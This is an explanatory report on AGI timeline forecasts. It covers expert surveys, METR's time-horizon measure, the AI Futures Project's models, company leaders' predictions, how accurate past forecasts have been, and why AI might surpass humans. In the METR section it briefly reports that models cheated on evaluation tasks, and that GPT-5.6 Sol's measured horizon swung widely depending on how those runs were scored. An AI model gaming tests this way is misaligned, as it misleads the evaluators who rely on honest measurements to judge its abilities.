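LEAP's experts apparently expect a long gap between AI that can do a day's programming and AGI. Their median forecast is that by 2030 AI will complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. Their median date for AGI, if it comes this century, is twenty years later. Someone who thinks AI with those programming skills will soon automate AI research would expect a much shorter gap.

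Forecasters disagree about that acceleration even when the question is specific. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so part of the disagreement is over whether AI will become that good at research.

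## What dates do trends, forecasting models and company leaders give?

Forecasts based on measured trends and models usually give earlier dates than expert surveys, and most of the recent ones fall between 2027 and the early 2030s. Most are for a milestone narrower than AGI, such as AI that can do a month of programming or replace a company's researchers, and the forecaster then has to argue that AGI will follow soon after.

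### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works:

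1. METR pays professionals to complete self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR scores the attempts automatically, and people review any that look like cheating.
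3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off where it crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 0.6, the agent has an 86% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 14% chance of completing a 64-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only about 1.6 hours, so it matters a great deal whether a headline figure is the 50% or the 80% horizon.

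An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chances can vary widely from one task to another. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks roughly as long as its horizon, then about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

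### The latest values

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since increased. METR's January 2026 revision, which expanded the task set from 170 to 228, gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 3 hours to over 12.

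By May 2026 the test was becoming too easy to measure the best models reliably. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

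The result of METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated. According to Metavert, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." The new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

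### Extending the trend to a month of work

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, its future length is:

T = T₀ × 2^(t/d)

If the horizon is T₀ today and its doubling time is d, it will reach length T after a time t = d × log₂(T / T₀).

In May 2026 the best measured 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long, so the horizon would have to double 5.75 times to reach it.

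| Doubling time | Time needed | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 17 months | October 2027 |
| Four months (close to the rate since 2023) | 23 months | April 2028 |
| Seven months (the original trend) | 40 months | September 2029 |

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that plausible errors in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. With a four-month doubling time, an error of that size in the starting value moves the date by only five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. Cheating has a larger effect, since the difference between 11 and 270 hours moves the date by about a year and a half.

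The trend might also speed up. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working month after about 18 months instead of 23. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, so the formula would give an infinite horizon in September 2029. An AI would have an infinite horizon if it could do any task a person can do, however long. But METR found that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve of this kind, and the shorter doubling times since then could reflect a one-time change of pace.

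### Does the trend apply to other work?

None of these dates is for the arrival of AGI. METR cautions that its testers start each task without context, as a new hire would, and that an employee who knows the project might finish much faster. The tasks also come mostly from software and related fields. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

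The third and probably most important caution is that a program can check METR's tasks automatically, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. Developers can train models on checkable work by rewarding correct answers, so progress there may be faster than elsewhere. The November results support this concern. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

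OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

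In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures like these to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He is clearly right about the level of ability. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, whereas in May the best models were already hard to measure with METR's test.

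He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon is growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply. The same rough calculation supports this, since it has the 80% horizon rising only from about 13 minutes to 16 between March and October. But the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. OpenAI's agents seem to be getting better quickly at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. This unreliability is a serious obstacle to replacing people, because a business can't leave an agent unsupervised if it often fails at simple tasks.

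### Thousands of ordinary work tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested AI on a much wider range of work. The team started with the US Department of Labor's list of tasks in each occupation and used GPT-4 to select those where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. They then wrote up to two realistic examples of each selected task. The final data cover 6,648 tasks and 41 models.

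People with experience in the relevant job rated each answer from 1 to 9, judging it as a manager would. A 7 meant a manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. Across all the models, including old and small ones, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9.

Task length made little difference. Making a task ten times longer lowered a 60% success rate by only about 7 percentage points. By contrast, in the METR-style example above, going from 8 hours to 80 would cut the agent's chances from 50% to about 12%. Mertens and colleagues therefore compare AI progress to a rising tide that lifts performance on nearly all tasks at once, rather than waves that crash over one group of tasks after another.

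Time horizons are also misleading when success rates barely fall as tasks get longer. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to about 70% in the third quarter of 2025. That gain was enough to offset more than five doublings in task length, so Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 months, even though only about one more answer in ten was usable.

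Mertens and colleagues instead base their projection for 2030 on failure rates, which halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. A 30% failure rate in late 2025 would fall to about 9% in early 2030 if it halved every two and a half years. Depending on the length of the task, they project success rates of 88–97% at the minimum standard and 78–91% for work better than an average worker's.

Even the top of that range would not amount to AGI under most work-based definitions. The selection left out purely physical tasks and tasks that GPT-4 rated as unlikely to benefit much from AI. The examples also came with written instructions, while much of an employee's job is finding out what needs doing. If a system produces usable work 90% of the time, someone still has to find the unusable 10%, which can take as long as doing the work.

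Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because computing power and algorithms may improve more slowly in the future. But their data end in the third quarter of 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up after that, so the projection may be too slow.

### From biological anchors to models of AI research

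Compute-based models estimate how much computing power it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI, and when somebody could afford it. The best-known early example is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. The report is now mainly of historical interest, but later models kept much of its structure.

Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations per second. She then used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a machine with similar abilities. One anchor was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. That takes about a billion (10^9) seconds, which gives 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 calculations. At the other extreme, an anchor counted the calculations performed by all the nervous systems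 in the history of evolution, which she estimated at about 10^41. The anchors in between were based on how much data a brain-sized neural network might need.

She gave each anchor a weight and projected hardware prices, improvements in algorithms and the most anyone would spend on training. This gave a median of about 2050 for "transformative AI," meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040.

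If the computation that a developer can afford grows tenfold every three years, choosing the highest anchor instead of the lowest moves the forecast back by 51 years. Critics also doubted that people can learn much about how to build an AI from the brain's computation, since an enormous computer running the wrong program would accomplish nothing.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organization, starts instead from what current AI systems can do. Its model still uses "effective compute," which combines hardware with better algorithms. A developer with twice as much hardware and an algorithm three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. The model first estimates when AI will automate coding and then when it will match researchers' "taste," their ability to choose good experiments. In the model, progress speeds up as AI takes over more of this work.

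In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, the forecasters used three trends to date the automation of coding: METR's time horizon, the revenue of the leading AI company and "coding uplift," or how many times faster programmers work with AI. They trusted uplift most, partly because it isn't clear what time horizon a fully automated programmer would need. The simple version assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, keeps doubling at a steady pace:

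time needed = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. These values give 5 × log₂(19 / 1), or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. But in April, Anthropic's employees had estimated their own uplift at 4 on average. With that starting figure and a doubling time of three and a half months, the formula gives January 2027.

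All three trends gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people estimated the inputs for every trend, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but they admit they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

### The AI Futures Project's newest forecasts

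The Project forecasts several milestones, and press reports often confuse them.

| Milestone | What it means | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Eli Lifland: mid-2030 (medians, April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 (November 2026) |
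| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 (November 2026) |

The April medians, from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), are out of date. A Superhuman AI Researcher could presumably also write code, so the November forecasts imply that an Automated Coder will probably arrive by the end of 2027.

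The Project uses "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI, so its November range of 35–65% puts the forecasters' medians for AGI close to the end of 2027, some before and some after. Their definition covers only intellectual work, and the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would have such a large effect by November.

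Lifland and colleagues responded in two ways. They made several simple extrapolations, which put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of the old model that matched the new speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. The second method is hard to trust, because the speed-up was so unlikely under the old model that it suggests the model has a flaw, which the surviving runs may share. Those runs would be a good guide if the model were right about how AI research works and the mismatch were due to chance. The researchers looked for the cause of the mismatch but did not reach a firm conclusion.

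The METR assessment is also difficult for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

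A simpler model gives a later date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 adjustable numbers, while the AI Futures Project's model has 33. Its criticism of the larger model is that a single number, which controls whether the time horizon's doublings get faster, could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The Project has since started using coding uplift, which partly answers this criticism. The simpler model dates from February, so it doesn't account for the speed-up at Anthropic.

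### Metaculus

Forecasts on Metaculus's two questions about general AI, the harder of which involves building a model car, also give early dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND review from early 2026, reports that forecasts on such questions had moved from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, or roughly 2030, even when the tests involved robotics.

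Metaculus users expect an AI that can build a model car to arrive decades before surveyed experts expect full automation of labor. Assembling one kit is much easier than doing every manual job, so the Metaculus date is weak evidence about when robots will be able to do most physical work.

### What company leaders predict

The RAND review also noted that some leaders of the top AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. The four predictions below predate METR's November findings, and each leader has a different system in mind.

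| Leader | Prediction | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (January 2026) | Possibly within one or two years, but perhaps much later | "Powerful AI": outperform Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and work alone for days or weeks |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI (October 2025) | A company goal of March 2028 | Carry out AI research as a true automated researcher |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (January 2026) | 50% chance by the end of the decade | Have all the cognitive abilities that people have, including scientific creativity |
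| Elon Musk, xAI (January 2026) | By the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Be smarter than any individual human |

These predictions differ in type as well as date. Hassabis gives a probability, while Amodei only describes what could happen. Altman's date is a target, and when he announced it he said OpenAI might completely fail to meet it. In November 2026 OpenAI said it was "making strong progress" toward that target, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Musk's prediction is the boldest, and it is the hardest to judge because "smarter" could mean many things.

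These leaders know things that other forecasters don't. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and that its employees were using such models in their research. Access to unreleased models is an advantage in predicting the next year, but a much smaller one in predictions about 2030, which depend on obstacles that nobody has reached yet.

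Company leaders also have a strong commercial interest in predicting early dates, which help attract investors, customers and staff. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public when METR's November results came out. But leaders also have a reason to avoid such predictions, since talk of imminent AGI invites regulation. Amodei has publicly called for AI companies to slow down, which is hard to explain as marketing.

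Insiders can be wrong without meaning to mislead. Anthropic's employees reported an average coding uplift of 4x in April, while a METR study that the AI Futures Project cited had measured between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought its figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, and the two groups had different tools. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo argues that the trend in such surveys can still be useful, because if employees always exaggerate their gains by the same factor, the doubling time will still be correct.

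The AI Futures Project has no AI system to sell, and its dates are about as early as Amodei's, so early forecasts can't be dismissed as marketing. But its forecasts are less independent of the companies than they appear, because it relies heavily on reports from Anthropic's employees and on evidence that METR could see only with Anthropic's permission. OpenAI's figures on its own research deserve more weight than its leaders' predictions, because a company trying to exaggerate its progress would be unlikely to announce that its agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that take a researcher two to four hours.

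## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. Since 2022, most forecasters have expected AI's scores on math and programming tests to rise more slowly than they did. But several people predicted that machines would match humans at everything, or replace a whole profession, by dates that have already passed.

### Predictions that came too soon

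In 1965 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 they still couldn't clean a hotel room or hold an ordinary conversation. Simon had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, a task most people find hard, and he seems to have expected easier-looking work to follow soon. Seeing, moving and understanding speech turned out to be much harder to program than proving theorems.

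In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this prediction as missed, since the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The increase is a good reason to reject Hinton's advice, but it doesn't show whether software reads scans better than radiologists, because hospitals can have other reasons to keep hiring them.

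### Test scores since 2022

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity, which included questions on AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the olympiad and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

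However, these forecasters were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

The same error appears in newer forecasts. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with results, including Todd's own as a member of the LEAP expert panel. He expected faster progress than most panelists did but still underestimated it on both benchmarks below. FrontierMath consists of extremely hard math problems with answers a computer can check. LiveCodeBench Pro consists of competitive programming problems. Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

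| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Median expert: 14%; Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Group medians: 3 to 3.5 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3.1 hours by early May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
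| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the experts' median forecast for the LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2030 was 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may explain why Todd gives a higher score for the same year.

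The time-horizon forecast began to look too low almost as quickly. When LEAP's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 and a little below the medians of the experts and superforecasters.

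Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can grow. Suppose a score starts at 2% and reaches 4% after six months. Someone who expects it to gain two points every six months will predict 10% two years after the start, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will predict 32%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but a forecast that assumes doubling can be much more accurate while scores are low.

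Todd expected some developments to come more slowly than they did, but he now thinks his prediction that the leading AI companies would have annualized revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high.

### Famous unsolved problems

The largest error was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

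LEAP's experts did better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The median expert correctly thought this more likely than not, but someone who gives 60% odds over fifteen years probably doesn't expect the event in the first two. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median of only 17 forecasters was December 2035. That question also requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it could resolve long after the proof is found.

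Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict this progress, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy."

### What optimists expected of 2025

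Forecasters who already expected fast progress had a better record on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers and followers to predict the year's results. Of the 421 people who answered, half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
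|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

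The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact. These readers expected a higher score for the end of 2025 than Todd later predicted for the end of 2026.

Respondents were much further off on revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8, so their forecasts would have been far too low even with the right starting figure. They also expected AI to worry the public much more than it did, so they didn't underestimate everything outside the laboratory.

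### How closely has "AI 2027" matched events?

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, in which AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The Project has since graded its own predictions by estimating how fast each measure moved compared with the scenario. For example, the scenario had the leading company's value rising from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached $500 billion around October, about six months after publication, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

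AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. This figure depends on how the graders combined the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so the plain average across all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. The graders averaged within categories first, to keep computing power from dominating, and got 58–66%.

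The forecast put the automation of coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 0.65 times the predicted pace, it would take about 32 months (21 / 0.65) and arrive in December 2027. The same calculation moves superintelligence from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Both dates assume that the pace stays constant, but the Project expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay these events further.

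In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. Part of the increase may come from the new grading method, which left out older predictions, including the scenario's benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One of these was that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85%, but the best score was only 74.5%.

The Project's estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research have been especially unstable. In August, the speed-up was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to put it five months ahead. Progress may have jumped, but such a large change in three months also suggests that nobody can measure the speed-up well.

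The scenario's written predictions have a mixed record too. It correctly described AI agents in 2025 as impressive but unreliable, and most useful to programmers. But it predicted that one American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the Project now thinks the lead was two months at most. It also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

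### Company leaders' dates

Elon Musk has repeatedly pushed back his date for AI that outperforms people. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). In January 2026 he said the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest (NDTV, 2026, *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End*). By September he expected AI to surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest (Jin, 2026, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*). His predicted date was about 20 months away in April 2024 and still 15 months away 29 months later.

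Other leaders have missed by less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger also marks as missed. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer (2026). Amodei was only slightly early about his own company, although Anthropic is not a typical employer of programmers.

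The Ledger gives the same verdict on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. This forecast is harder to grade because "join the workforce" could mean many things. Observer found that agents did very well in coding and research that year but poorly with consumers. For instance, OpenAI's shopping feature had disappointing results in a trial with Walmart.

Only one of the five settled forecasts in the Ledger came true, but the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so this isn't a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts succeed. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

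Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that what company leaders predict within six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. The wait can therefore be three times as long as predicted. If Musk's original 20 months also tripled, his deadline for AI to become smarter than any human would move to April 2029. Amodei's best-known prediction is also still open. In 2025 he said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

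### Jobs and economic growth

Forecasts of small economic effects have held up so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and as of October 2026 he saw none. AI may still have hurt some groups. Observer reports that unemployment among recent US graduates was 5.7% at the end of 2025, compared with 4.4% overall, and blames AI for taking over entry-level tasks. But Chivers (2026) notes in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* that many economists attribute the rise in graduate unemployment to high interest rates.

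AI can spread faster than expected without much effect on GDP. If people use AI for 5.7% of work tasks and it saves them a fifth of the time on each, they save about 1.1% of their working time in total. A saving of that size over several years would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the economy.

The success of these forecasts is weak evidence about the next few years, because a forecast of little change is right in most years, including the year before a large change. Longer-range forecasts can't be graded yet. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, from Klement on Investing, summarizes a survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which respondents expected moderate AI progress to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth over five years, and rapid progress to add substantially more.

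### Are AGI forecasts too slow as well?

Forecasters who underestimated FrontierMath scores may also have put AGI too late, but their benchmark errors don't prove it. None of the main survey or model forecasts of AGI has been settled. Until AGI exists, we can only identify forecasts that put it too early, such as Simon's, and can't know whether LEAP's median date of 2050 is too late.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which centered on the 2050s, about twenty years too late. That judgment may be right, but it compares her forecast with newer forecasts, not with the arrival of AGI. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a widely read 2024 essay, still lists the essay's prediction of AGI by 2027 as open.

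Benchmark questions also favor skills that are easy to measure, because forecasting organizers need a clear result, which FrontierMath provides. AI may also improve fastest on this kind of checkable work, as with METR's tasks. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose tidy problems are unlike research on a program with millions of lines of code. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that AI's effects are sometimes harder to see in real-world data than in simulated tests.

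The misses are also correlated. A better general model raises scores in math, programming and computer use at the same time, so five forecasts from the same 18 months that were too low are much weaker evidence than five independent misses would be.

The forecast about famous math problems is stronger evidence, because solving one is a real achievement rather than a test result. But it mostly shows that researchers misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive. The survey's forecast was 2054 for solving a famous problem and 2042 for HLMI, which covers every task. AI solved a famous problem first, while the best agent tested on the *Remote Labor Index* in July 2026 could complete only about one freelance project in six. Beating the math forecast by about thirty years doesn't mean AI is that far ahead of forecasts in architecture or nursing.

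How much people should revise their AGI forecasts depends on the reasoning behind them. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 because they thought AI would struggle with hard math for decades should now expect it much sooner. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away, has less reason to change his mind, because he doubts that benchmarks are a good measure of progress toward AGI.

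Superforecasters' general record doesn't seem to justify giving their AGI dates extra weight, since they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was also unrelated to their views of long-term risks. One question in that tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1%, and experts at 9%.

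## Why might machines pass the best humans instead of stopping at their level?

AI could pass the best humans at many kinds of intellectual work because human ability isn't a natural limit and software has advantages that brains lack. It arguably already has in parts of mathematics and physics. The evidence is much weaker for work whose quality is hard to check. This doesn't depend on how AGI is defined, since a machine can pass people at one task while still far behind them at another.

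The argument has three premises:

1. Human ability reflects the limits of human bodies and lives, not the highest level of ability possible.
2. Software escapes several of those limits. It can run faster than a brain and work without rest, and developers can copy it and give every copy what one version has learned.
3. Training by trial and error, against a reliable check, can take a machine beyond the human examples it started with.

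If all three are true, AI that reaches human level at a task has no particular reason to stop there.

There is little reason to think human ability is the upper limit for machines, just as the speed of the fastest bird was not the limit for aircraft. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and evolution shaped it for survival rather than mathematics. Even a great mathematician gets perhaps fifty working years and spends the first few learning what earlier mathematicians knew.

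Even if a higher level is possible, engineers may not be able to reach it. The third premise matters most because AI that could learn only from people might well stall near their level once it ran out of better examples.

### Ten thousand copies of a physicist

A developer who improves a model can install the new version everywhere at once, while a physicist who masters a new method has to teach it to each colleague separately. Released models mostly don't keep learning, so for now experience passes between their copies through retraining or written notes.

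A single model can also know several fields in depth. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen describes an AI proof that went beyond a theorem he published in 2016. He thinks the proof used techniques that operator theorists and functional analysts probably knew collectively.

Two published figures suggest what copying could do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at a total cost of $116.28, or about $2.33 per problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in 88 hours. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says AI model solved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) says "up to 10,000,"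 so the agents may not all have run the whole time.

Now suppose that OpenAI puts 10,000 copies of Astra to work on physics problems like these. The calculation needs four assumptions:

- OpenAI has the computing capacity. Its September agents ran on a different, unreleased model, which may need more or less.
- Each copy takes eight hours per problem, the time limit for most problems in the test.
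- A human expert takes a full working day, the top of Chandra and colleagues' estimate for a typical problem.
- The price and the accuracy stay the same at this scale.

Each copy works around the clock and finishes a problem every eight hours, so together the copies finish 30,000 a day. This costs about $70,000 a day and matches the output of roughly 30,000 experts. The result is only a rough guide, because the copies would probably need much less than eight hours per problem, and many experts would also need less than a day.

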